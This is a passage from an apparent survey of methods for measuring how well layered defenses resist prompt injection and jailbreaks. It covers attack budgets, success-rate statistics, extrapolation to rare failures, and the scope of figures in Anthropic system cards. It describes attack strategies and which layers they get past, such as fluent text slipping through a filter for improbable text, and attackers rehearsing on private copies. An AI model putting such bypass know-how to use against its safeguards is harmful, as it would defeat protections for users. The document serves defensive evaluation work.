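The apparent value of an extra layer can also depend on the number of attempts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer with extended reasoning, Anthropic found that additional safeguards cut the attack success rate at one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Both rates are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had about 14 scenarios and the results differed by only one. The safeguards probably didn't make things worse, but there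 is no sign that they stopped an attacker who kept trying. For Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, the same safeguards halved the rate at 200 attempts, from 28.6% to 14.3%, but that is a difference of only two scenarios.

Larger budgets also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes, because the ASR at k counts a scenario as broken after one success, even a falsely reported one. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successful and its errors are independent, then after 100 attempts it will have marked about 63% of the unbroken scenarios as broken. Real errors tend to repeat on similar texts, so the overcount is usually smaller. A program that checks for the exact tool call largely avoids the problem, which is one reason to prefer such checks when testing with large budgets.

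### Counting the budget

Testers often measure an attacker's budget in queries to the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defends this unit for jailbreak research. Every attacker who can't see inside the model has to query it, and the tester can count the queries exactly. Each query also exposes the attacker to rate limits, abuse detection and account suspension. Computing operations are hard to estimate for commercial models, and two attacks that use the same amount of computation may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker.

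He et al. compared jailbreak attacks at equal budgets and found that the ranking depended on the size of the budget. They tested the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using 200 harmful requests. One attack, TAP, uses a language model to search for better prompts. Another, Best-of-N, keeps sending randomly altered copies of the same request.

| Queries per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
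| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP is clearly better for an attacker with five queries. At 100 queries the two attacks are about equally good, with Best-of-N ahead by nine requests out of 200. A tester who compared them only at five queries might conclude that Best-of-N's random changes are a minor threat, which would mislead a developer who lets users retry freely.

Counting only queries to the target leaves out the work an attacker does between them. The attack that needed the fewest queries in this study succeeded after an average of 3.9 per request, but it can call its own language model repeatedly to rewrite a prompt before sending it, while Best-of-N calls no such model. For this reason, He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's model separately. None of the attacks driven by a language model did best on both measures at every level of success.

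Damianakis and Psounis instead gave attackers equal computing time, including the time for one-time training. They attacked an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 949 scenarios from AgentDojo. Their own attack program, AutoPI, needs no training and can refine one known injection or try many techniques in turn.

| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt, without training | ASR at 1 attempt | Attempts that equal computing time allows | ASR at that budget |
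|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH, a model trained to attack | 1.8 | 42.6% | 41 | 84.1% |
| PIMiner, with a library of strategies | about 14 | 31.9% | 32 | 57.3% |
| AutoPI, refining one injection | 0.6 | 10.4% | 601 | 68.2% |
| AutoPI, trying many techniques | 0.6 | 10.4% | 529 | 42.9% |

The first AutoPI strategy used only three quarters of the computing time, so its 68.2% is a lower bound. PIMiner succeeds three times as often on the first attempt but does worse when both get the same computing time, because one PIMiner attempt takes as much time as about 24 of AutoPI's. The first-attempt comparison is the better guide to an attacker who gets one live attempt, and the equal-time comparison is better for one who rehearses on their own hardware.

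The calculation favors Damianakis and Psounis's method, since its main strength is cheap attempts, but their accounting is fairly generous to its closest rival, CtH. They estimate that training CtH takes at least 78 GPU-hours. Its developers trained the released version against paid commercial models and didn't publish the cost, so the true total may be much higher. However, an attacker who uses one trained model against many products can spread the training cost across them until it hardly matters.

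GPU-hours can be counted in different ways. Damianakis and Psounis estimated them from the number of tokens the models generated, at 800 tokens per GPU-second, because the hours they measured included time when the processors were idle. Their totals also include the target model's computing time, which someone attacking a commercial product pays for only indirectly, through subscription or usage fees.

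Converting all these costs to money would make them comparable, but prices change and vary by buyer. For the hosted Haiku 5.5, Damianakis and Psounis report only the number of attempts because their cost figures leave out the provider's fees.

Human effort is even harder to convert. The 464 people in Dziemian and colleagues' competition averaged about 585 attempts each, but the average doesn't show how long they thought between attempts or how skilled they were. An experienced attacker who knows the product may achieve more in an hour than thousands of automated queries would, or much less if the product can only be broken by patient trial and error.

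A query budget per scenario also doesn't account for what the attacker learned in other scenarios. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the strongest attacker started without prepared strategies and had 150 queries per scenario. With that budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the attacker couldn't take lessons from one scenario to the next, and in 5% when it could. A real attacker learns from earlier scenarios, so the total number of queries over the whole test matters as well as the limit for each scenario. With 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios, that total could reach 32,000.

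Since the choice of budget can change the ranking, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for reporting results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. Otherwise, a tester who has seen the whole curve can quote the point that looks best.

### The same budget in different hands

Two attackers with the same number of queries can also get very different results. Kurakin and colleagues ran the same kind of attack with four attacker models of increasing ability, each with 150 queries per scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 76% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and 34% against the strongest. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three weaker models and 87% of those by the strongest.

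If Google had tested Argon only with the weaker attackers, it would have reported perfect resistance. Any robustness figure measured with an automated attacker therefore becomes outdated as attackers get access to better models, even if the defense doesn't change.

These percentages are specific to an unusual test, in which the attacker's goal was a random tool call unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source when its knowledge of what looks dangerous doesn't help. A model might resist better if the injected instruction were to send money to a stranger.

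They also switched off the protections that Google places around its models, so the main results describe only one layer. In a smaller test with those protections on, a different attacker model targeted Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The scenarios, attacker and budget also differed from those in the main tests, so comparing the two results would not show how much the outer layers contribute.

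People and programs also find different weaknesses, so a low success rate for old human attacks doesn't rule out a much higher one for a new automated attack. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But developers have had time to train against attacks of this kind, and the contestants wrote them for other models. A person who attacked the new models directly might do better.

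An attack's success against a layer can depend a lot on the type of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main search got past the guard model, the strongest layer in the stack, on 3% of behaviors. A second attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, got past the guard on 19% with about a thirtieth of the main search's budget, although it succeeded far less often overall.

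One possible reason is that the guard is a large, slow model, so the first search ran it only on batches of its most promising prompts. Whatever the reason, a tester with only the first attack would have concluded that the guard was nearly unbeatable and that more computing time was unlikely to change that. The seven-layer stack's 2.3% failure rate depends on this guard, so it is evidence only about that kind of search.

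Weaker layers can be even more sensitive to the type of attack. The filter for improbable text in the same study blocked every prompt that ended in a computer-optimized string of characters, but none of the 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. An attacker who uses fluent text therefore needs no extra budget to get past that filter, and no budget is large enough to get a single fixed string through.

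For this reason, the ASR alone is a poor summary of a test. With the same number of attempts (529) on the Qwen agent, Damianakis and Psounis broke 67% of scenarios by refining one injection and 43% by trying many techniques. But the first strategy succeeded with 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue, while the second succeeded with 31. The first strategy better measures how easily the agent breaks, but the second finds more of the weaknesses that the developer needs to fix. A new layer that stops one technique would probably also reduce the second strategy's success less.

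### Which budget is realistic?

Someone who attacks a deployed product usually has separate budgets for rehearsing on their own account and for live attempts. They can rehearse at length, though this takes time and money, and the provider may notice. They can make fewer live attempts because each one can leave evidence. If an attacker emails the same person fifty versions of the resignation letter attack, they all stay in the inbox, and any of them could lead the victim or the provider to investigate.

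To imitate this, a tester can search for attacks on a copy of the product with a large budget, then send each attack once to a fresh copy. How well the attacks carry over depends on how closely the copy used for the search matches the one attacked. Damianakis and Psounis tried a rough version of this test. They replayed injections that had already worked against the Qwen agent without added protection, sending each one once, unchanged, to the same agent behind a defense that restricts what it can do.

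In the 351 scenarios that all the defenses supported, 7.7% of the injections worked again behind Progent, the rule-based check on tool calls. The figures for two similar systems, DRIFT and ROPE, were 2.6% and 8.3%. The defenses also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacker had never seen the defenses, so someone who can rehearse on the full product would succeed at least this often. The rates are a useful estimate for an attacker who knows which model a company uses but nothing about the layers around it.

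Detection can limit live attempts more tightly than cost does. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failed attempt gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and being caught ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and nobody notices the failures, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If 5% of failures lead to detection, the chance of success drops to 17%, and if 20% do, it drops to 5%. Monitoring can therefore help as much as another filter, even though it doesn't change the success rate of a single attempt and wouldn't improve the result of most tests.

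This works only if the response stops the attacker. Blocking an account achieves little if opening another takes a minute. Detecting rehearsals would help more than detecting live attempts, because the attacker may need only one live attempt, but the provider would have to recognize that an account is practicing attacks on itself. The formula also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, but if the victim's setup is one of the resistant scenarios, further attempts mostly add risk for the attacker.

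The formulas for repeated attempts assume one attacker and one victim. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public web page or in a shared document can also affect any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target or try twice. If 100,000 agents read a page and the injection works on 0.3% of them, about 300 users are affected. A success rate that seems very low to one user can still be attractive to the attacker.

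For this kind of attack, the ASR at one attempt is the right starting point, provided the tester uses the same text across many users' tasks. Many adaptive tests don't do this. Damianakis and Psounis gave their attacker the user's current request and wrote a separate injection for each scenario, an advantage they acknowledge real attackers seldom have. Someone who plants text on a public page has to write one version for everybody, which probably lowers the success rate per reader, but rehearsal can help the attacker find a version that works on many tasks.

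The 100,000 readers are also not independent trials, because many of them use the same product with the same model and defense layers. An injection that works on one reader may work on thousands, and a small change to the product may stop it for all of them. The number of users affected then depends on how quickly the developer notices the page and updates the defense, and a test that ends at a fixed number of attempts doesn't measure that.

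## What can be said about failures too rare to observe?

An injection that works once in 10,000 tries is still dangerous on a widely read page, but a developer who tried it 300 times before release would have a 97% chance of seeing no successes. Tests of good stacks often end this way, and the developer then has to work out how large the true rate could be.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^n, which is very small if *p* is large. Testers conventionally reject any *p* that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest rate they can't reject solves (1 − *p*)^n = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper bound

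*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test in which no attack succeeds across 129 browser scenarios is therefore compatible with a true success rate of 1 in 44. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent attempts, all of which have to fail. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, that many attempts would produce about three successes on average. For the stack to have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about 13 times lower than 1 in 10,000. A single success raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of attempts.

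Some testers report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is about 3.7/n when all n attacks fail. For the open-source injection filter described earlier, which stopped all 20 attacks, this interval puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 17%, compared with 14% for a one-sided 95% bound.

The bound covers only successes that the grader detects, so if the grader misses half of the real ones, the bound on the true rate doubles. The attempts also have to be a fresh sample. Suppose 300 attacks produce four successes, and the developer patches the stack against those four and reruns all 300 without a success. The rerun doesn't show that the true rate is below 1%, because the developer has fitted the stack to those attacks.

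### Many attempts in few scenarios

A tester could reach 30,000 attempts by attacking ten inboxes 3,000 times each. If every attack failed, that would be good evidence that those ten inboxes are hard to break, but weak evidence about other inboxes. If a fifth of all inboxes were easy to break, ten chosen at random would include none of them 11% of the time. The n in the 3/n rule is the number of inboxes here, and the exact form of the rule gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of inboxes that are vulnerable.

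Statisticians handle the cases in between with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. With K scenarios and m attempts in each, it is

K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same scenario. At ρ = 0 every attempt counts in full, and at ρ = 1 only the number of scenarios matters. With ρ = 0.2, the 30,000 attempts on ten inboxes are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the upper bound is nearly 6% instead of 0.01%. More attempts on the same inboxes would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ. The same 30,000 attempts spread over 3,000 inboxes would be equivalent to about 10,700 independent ones.

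The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a clean test. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because all the results are the same. The tester has to use a value estimated on a weaker version of the stack, or be cautious and count only the scenarios. When the figure is an ASR at k attempts, each scenario gives one result whatever k is, so the number of scenarios is the right count.

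Success rates measured on small sets of scenarios are noisy even when attacks often succeed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran jailbreak attacks on ten prompts, repeating each attack with five random seeds. The success rate varied between seeds by up to 20 percentage points in most configurations and by 50 in one, partly because a single changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points.

### Checking a tiny product

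Multiplying the bypass rates of individual layers easily produces figures too small to confirm in practice. If four layers each let through 10% of 300 attacks, the product is 0.01%, based on only 1,200 checks. Confirming that figure on the assembled stack would take 30,000 attacks or more. A fifth such layer lowers the product to 1 in 100,000, which would take 300,000 attacks to confirm, more than all 464 people in the public competition described earlier made together.

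Disproving such a figure can take far fewer attacks than verifying it, though. If the layers miss so many of the same attacks that the stack lets through 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A few hundred attempts can therefore show that a product of 0.01% is badly wrong, even though they can't verify it.

*Conditional testing* helps estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. The tester measures each layer's failure rate only on attacks that got past the earlier layers, then multiplies these rates. By the chain rule, the product is the exact joint failure rate for a fixed stream of attacks.

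Screening attacks this way reduces the number of attempts only if the tester refills the sample at each stage, since an ordinary end-to-end test also stops at the first layer that blocks an email. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails get past the classifier. The tester rewords those 100 until 1,000 versions get past it, then tries them on the judge. The tester refills the sample the same way from the emails that get past the judge, and tries those on the third layer. If each layer misses 10% of what reaches it, three rounds of 1,000 emails give an estimate of the 0.1% joint miss rate with a standard error of about 16% of that rate. Sending fresh emails through the whole stack would take about 37,000 attempts to reach the same precision.

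Refilling also gives a tighter bound when no attack gets through the whole stack. Suppose the first two layers each let through 30 of 300 attacks and the third lets through none of 300. The upper limits on their pass rates are about 14%, 14% and 1.4%, set slightly higher than usual so that all three hold together 95% of the time. Their product bounds the whole stack's pass rate at about 0.03%. Getting the same bound by testing the whole stack directly would take about 10,000 attacks, with none getting through.

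These savings assume that the reworded emails behave like fresh, independent attacks that pass the earlier layers. Ten versions of one email are likely to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample may be closer to 100 than to 1,000. Each later layer must also receive the earlier layers' actual output, including any text they rewrote or marked. The rates describe one stream of attacks, so they don't apply to an attacker who searches for emails that beat the whole stack.

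### Extrapolating from a small budget

A tester who can run only 50 attempts per scenario may still want to know the ASR at 1,000. Applying the formula for repeated attempts to each scenario separately underestimates this ASR, because a scenario where all 50 attacks failed gets an estimated success rate of zero and is treated as unbreakable.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the whole spread of success rates instead. They assume that each scenario has its own fixed success rate per attempt and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more scenarios have rates close to zero. The tester counts the successes in each scenario and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. At large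 budgets, the model implies that the share of unbroken scenarios shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so

ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

where n is the budget tested. If 60% of scenarios fall within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three jailbreak attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 harmful requests as scenarios. With 50 attempts per request, the Beta forecast of ASR at 1,000 attempts was off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the scenario-by-scenario method. With 200 attempts, the average errors fell to 1.3 and 5.5 points. In one case, random changes to the text eventually succeeded on 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The Beta forecast from 100 attempts was 89.4%, and the scenario-by-scenario forecast was 77.2%. The Beta forecast also needs a reasonable number of scenarios,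 though its error rose only from 1.7 to 2.9 points when it was fitted to 40 requests instead of 159.

The method can also run in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. For three combinations of attack, model and grader, it forecast 466 attempts (the actual number was 484), 382 (actual 320) and 197 (actual 223).

These forecasts are good, but they are for models that break easily. In every combination in the main test, attacks succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts. If a stack never fails in the first 50 attempts, the method has nothing to fit, because scenarios that break once in 100,000 attempts could give the same clean result as scenarios that never break.

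### Is there a power law?

Feng and colleagues' formula is a power law with a fixed exponent, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken scenarios by the same factor. Two other 2026 studies dispute this.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when nobody added adversarial text to the request and a much faster, exponential decline when someone did. They call the added text prompt injection, though the user adds it, which makes it a jailbreak. Their formula for the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is

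unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C and ν are constants, and μ depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the added text gives every request at least some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, showed the exponential pattern under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law.

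Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law and that the exponential may only reflect a small test set. In Biroli's model, the requests' success rates are roughly log-normal. Very low rates are then rarer than in a Beta distribution, so the resistant requests run out sooner and the exponent keeps growing with more attempts. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred or more, with no sign of levelling off.

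The unbroken share eventually declines exponentially because any test set has a hardest request. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the share depends on that one request, and each attempt has the same chance of breaking it. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the requests and found that the exponential took over earlier in smaller subsets.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose 30% of scenarios are still unbroken after 100 attempts. The table uses invented but plausible parameters.

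| Shape of the curve | Unbroken after 1,000 | Unbroken after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exponent of 0.4 | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| Exponent of 0.4 at 100 attempts, rising by 0.2 with each tenfold increase | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Exponent of 0.4 with an exponential term (μ = 0.001) | 4.9% | about 0.0002% |

Biroli ran the more demanding test, fitting forecasts on up to 100 attempts and checking them at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the forecast unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. Feng and colleagues' own results lean the same way. Their forecast was below the true ASR in nine of the twelve combinations and above it in two, as expected if the exponent grows with N.

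The dispute with Halder and colleagues is harder to settle because the studies used different attacks. Biroli mostly added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, with random character changes as a check, and acknowledges that the paper's model doesn't describe attacks that refine their text step by step. Halder and colleagues found the exponential using text that a program had refined this way. Such text could give even the hardest request a real minimum chance of success. Running the same refined attack on larger and larger sets of requests would help separate the two explanations, because an effect of a small test set should move to higher budgets as the set grows.

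For now, a developer should treat a fixed power law as an optimistic forecast, since both alternatives have more scenarios falling at large budgets.

Biroli's work also shows how much a low rate can depend on the grader. One automated grader flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind check, a human agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. As real failures get rarer, false flags make up a larger share of those reported. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the grader wrongly flags one failed attempt in 1,000, about ten of every eleven reported successes are false.

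### Forecasting the worst of many attacks

The curve-fitting studies estimate how quickly resistant scenarios fall to repeated attempts. A developer with a strong stack may worry more about the one unusually effective email among the 100,000 that attackers will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast this risk from a much smaller sample.

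Their method gets more out of each failed attack by measuring how close it came. Two attacks that both fail on the first try may have success rates of 1% and one in a billion, and repeated runs or the model's own output probabilities can tell them apart. The tester converts each attack's success probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that for many distributions the top scores follow a straight line:

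ln(share of attacks scoring above *s*) = *a* × *s* + *b*

The tester fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extends the line to the score that only one attack in *n* would exceed.

Suppose the best attack in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in attacks, to about 2.7 for the best attack in 10,000 (a 0.2% success probability) and about 1.8 for the best in 100,000 (1.7%). A test of 1,000 attacks, each tried once, would very probably have recorded no successes.

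Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their versions before safety training, using machine-written questions about how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

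To save compute, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts for the worst question were off by an average of 17 percentage points. They were correct in 75% of cases about whether that question would succeed more than half the time. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to get the probabilities with less.

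### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by making it common and then correcting for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to the harmful replies of open models. They built an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the difference between its average activations on unsafe and safe examples. This copy gives harmful replies far more often. They then weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

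estimated harm probability = (1/k) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

The sum covers k replies *x* from the unsafe copy. *P* is the probability that the original produces exactly *x*, *Q* is the probability that the copy does, and *h* is 1 if the grader labels *x* harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, if 250 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful and the original is on average 5,000 times less likely to write them, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original would find at least one harmful reply only about 5% of the time.

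The method works well only if the copy stays close to the original. Otherwise the weights vary so much that a few replies dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the first few words of each reply, and searched for the settings that made the weights vary least. Across five open models and 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

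The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful reply, since there was nothing to compare against. The method's accuracy is therefore established only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, while some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate can also be too low, with no sign of the error, if the unsafe copy rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that the original sometimes does.

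A developer could in principle use this method on a stack by counting a reply as harmful only if it also gets past the later layers. That would require the model's weights, which companies that build on a hosted model don't have. An attack on an agent may also run over many steps, and the importance weights multiply across steps, which would probably make the estimate much noisier. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations but tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

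Angell and colleagues also provide a practical estimate of the chance of any harmful reply, which Jones and colleagues lacked. Angell's team split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to forecast the worst of the rest, and found that the forecasts matched well.

### The chance of finding something new

A developer who has fixed every failure found so far may care less about the overall failure rate than about the chance that the next attack reveals an unknown weakness. Software testers face the same problem in *fuzzing*, where a program feeds a huge number of generated inputs to the software under test and checks for crashes. They borrowed a solution from ecologists, who estimate the chance that the next animal they observe belongs to an unrecorded species.

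The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next attack triggers a new kind of failure. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of attacks. Any of the attacks could have come last, and the last one would have revealed a new kind of failure exactly when no other attack triggered that kind. If 1,000 attacks trigger 40 kinds of failure and six of these appear only once, the estimate is about 0.6%.

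With no failures, the estimate would be zero, which is useless. *STADS* (2018) avoids this by counting the different paths that inputs take through the program, most of them harmless. A new vulnerability has to lie on a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new vulnerability. In one fuzzing run, the estimated bound was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 8 in ten million after a day. A tester of a stacked defense could count combinations of layer verdicts and proposed actions in the same way. However, a dangerous email might well produce a combination already seen with harmless emails, and then the bound would fail.

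Good–Turing assumes the tests are independent draws from one fixed source. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that reached something new and modify them further. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer learns, so an estimate of residual risk based on its whole history is too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this error *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators that correct for it. An attacker who rewrites an email after each refusal learns similarly, so the Good–Turing estimate is probably too low for adaptive attacks on a stack as well.

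A tester who keeps checking the estimate and stops when it looks good introduces another bias, because a lucky run can end the test early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester looks. It uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new failure is below some value *u*. Each test without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ*u*, and each new failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − *u*), where λ sets the stake. If the true chance is *u* or more, the odds are never in the gambler's favor, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. If the gambler does reach twenty dollars, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the true chance is below *u*.

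With the highest stake and no new failures, the gambler reaches twenty dollars once *u* exceeds about 3/n, the same bound as for a clean test. The chance of a new failure falls as testing goes on, so a gambler who starts too early loses money on failures that were still easy to find. Li and colleagues therefore average over many stakes and starting times, which makes their bound somewhat higher. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even than an uncorrected one.

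Their definition of a new failure is flexible enough to suit developers who patch as they test, since they can choose to count only failures that the existing fixes wouldn't have stopped. But the basic method samples from a fixed distribution of ordinary use, and the extension to other distributions assumes that the tester knows how they differ. This is reasonable for an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file by accident, but much less so for one that attackers are trying to hijack.

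### When the attack changes

Every method in this section extrapolates from the attacks in the test to more attacks of the same kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing estimate to an attacker with similar or fewer resources, whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's. Feng and colleagues warn that their α and β describe one set of requests, one attack and one grader. Jones and colleagues assume that the questions in the test and in real use come from the same distribution.

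Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Even a precise estimate for the original wording would have been almost useless for predicting the model's response to other wordings. Estimating over many rewordings avoids this problem, as the successful forecasts on the held-out requests show, but those requests came from the same language model with the same instructions.

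A deliberately different attack can give a very different result. One off-the-shelf method never beat McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline. A tester who had only that method could have run it 30,000 times and reported an upper bound of 0.01% on its success rate. The bound would have been correct for that method but far too low for the one designed to beat the pipeline. More attempts with the same method would make the bound more precise, but no more relevant to an attacker who uses a different one.

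Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts on live traffic, so that the developer can see the most dangerous queries getting closer to success and act before one succeeds. This would help when attackers improve gradually and their failed attempts are visible, but it would do little against someone who perfects an email on a private copy of the product and sends it once.

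## What do the figures published by AI developers cover?

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document describing how it tested the model. The prompt injection figures in these cards hold only for the layers and attackers in the test. To apply a figure to a product, a reader has to find out which layers the testers switched on, whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts and scenarios there were, and who the attackers were.

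Anthropic's cards are useful because they give many results both with and without the outer safeguards. The most detailed tables are in the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July). Anthropic released a newer model, Opus 5.5, in September and announced two more in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Four tests of Claude Opus 5

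In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports four prompt injection tests. The results below are for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

| Test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Broken, model alone | Broken, with outer layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Replayed from human contestants | 15 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Attack program trained on earlier models | 200 | 13 | 4 |
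| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Attack program optimized on the same scenarios | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Found by professional testers | 10 | 11 | 0 |

The Gray Swan benchmark replaces the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.5. It contains 1,130 contest attacks that worked on many models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. Nobody adapted the attacks to Opus 5, and Anthropic ran its own models without outer safeguards, so the benchmark measures one layer against a fixed set of attacks.

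The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The outer layer in both is a set of probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In computer use, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against the model without the probes. All 15 were in the same scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and none succeeded in the other 13.

Anthropic considers these two tests harsher than real life, because the attacker optimizes on the test scenarios and gets many tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and repeated attempts may expose them. The point about access is fair, but an attacker who rehearses on their own account has some of the same advantages.

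### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The browser test attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the zero a big deal because OpenAI had conceded that the problem may never be fully solved. The test comes close to a real product, since the model ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A program checked whether each injection reached its goal. The safeguards were *auto mode*, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

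The attacks were older than the model, however. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says professional testers found them by attacking Opus 4.7, and warns that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. The Opus 5 card gives exactly the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the attacks are almost certainly the same. Anthropic calls this an adaptive evaluation, but the attacks were adapted to Opus 4.7 and only replayed against Opus 5 behind auto mode.

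The safeguards could also make a difference in only about 11 of the 129 scenarios, because Opus 5 alone resisted every attack in 118. No attack succeeded against the whole stack, but by the rule for tests without successes, the true rate could still be up to 2.3% of scenarios. The evidence for auto mode's own contribution is much weaker. Even if it stopped the attacks in all 11 scenarios, it could still miss attacks in up to 24% of similar scenarios.

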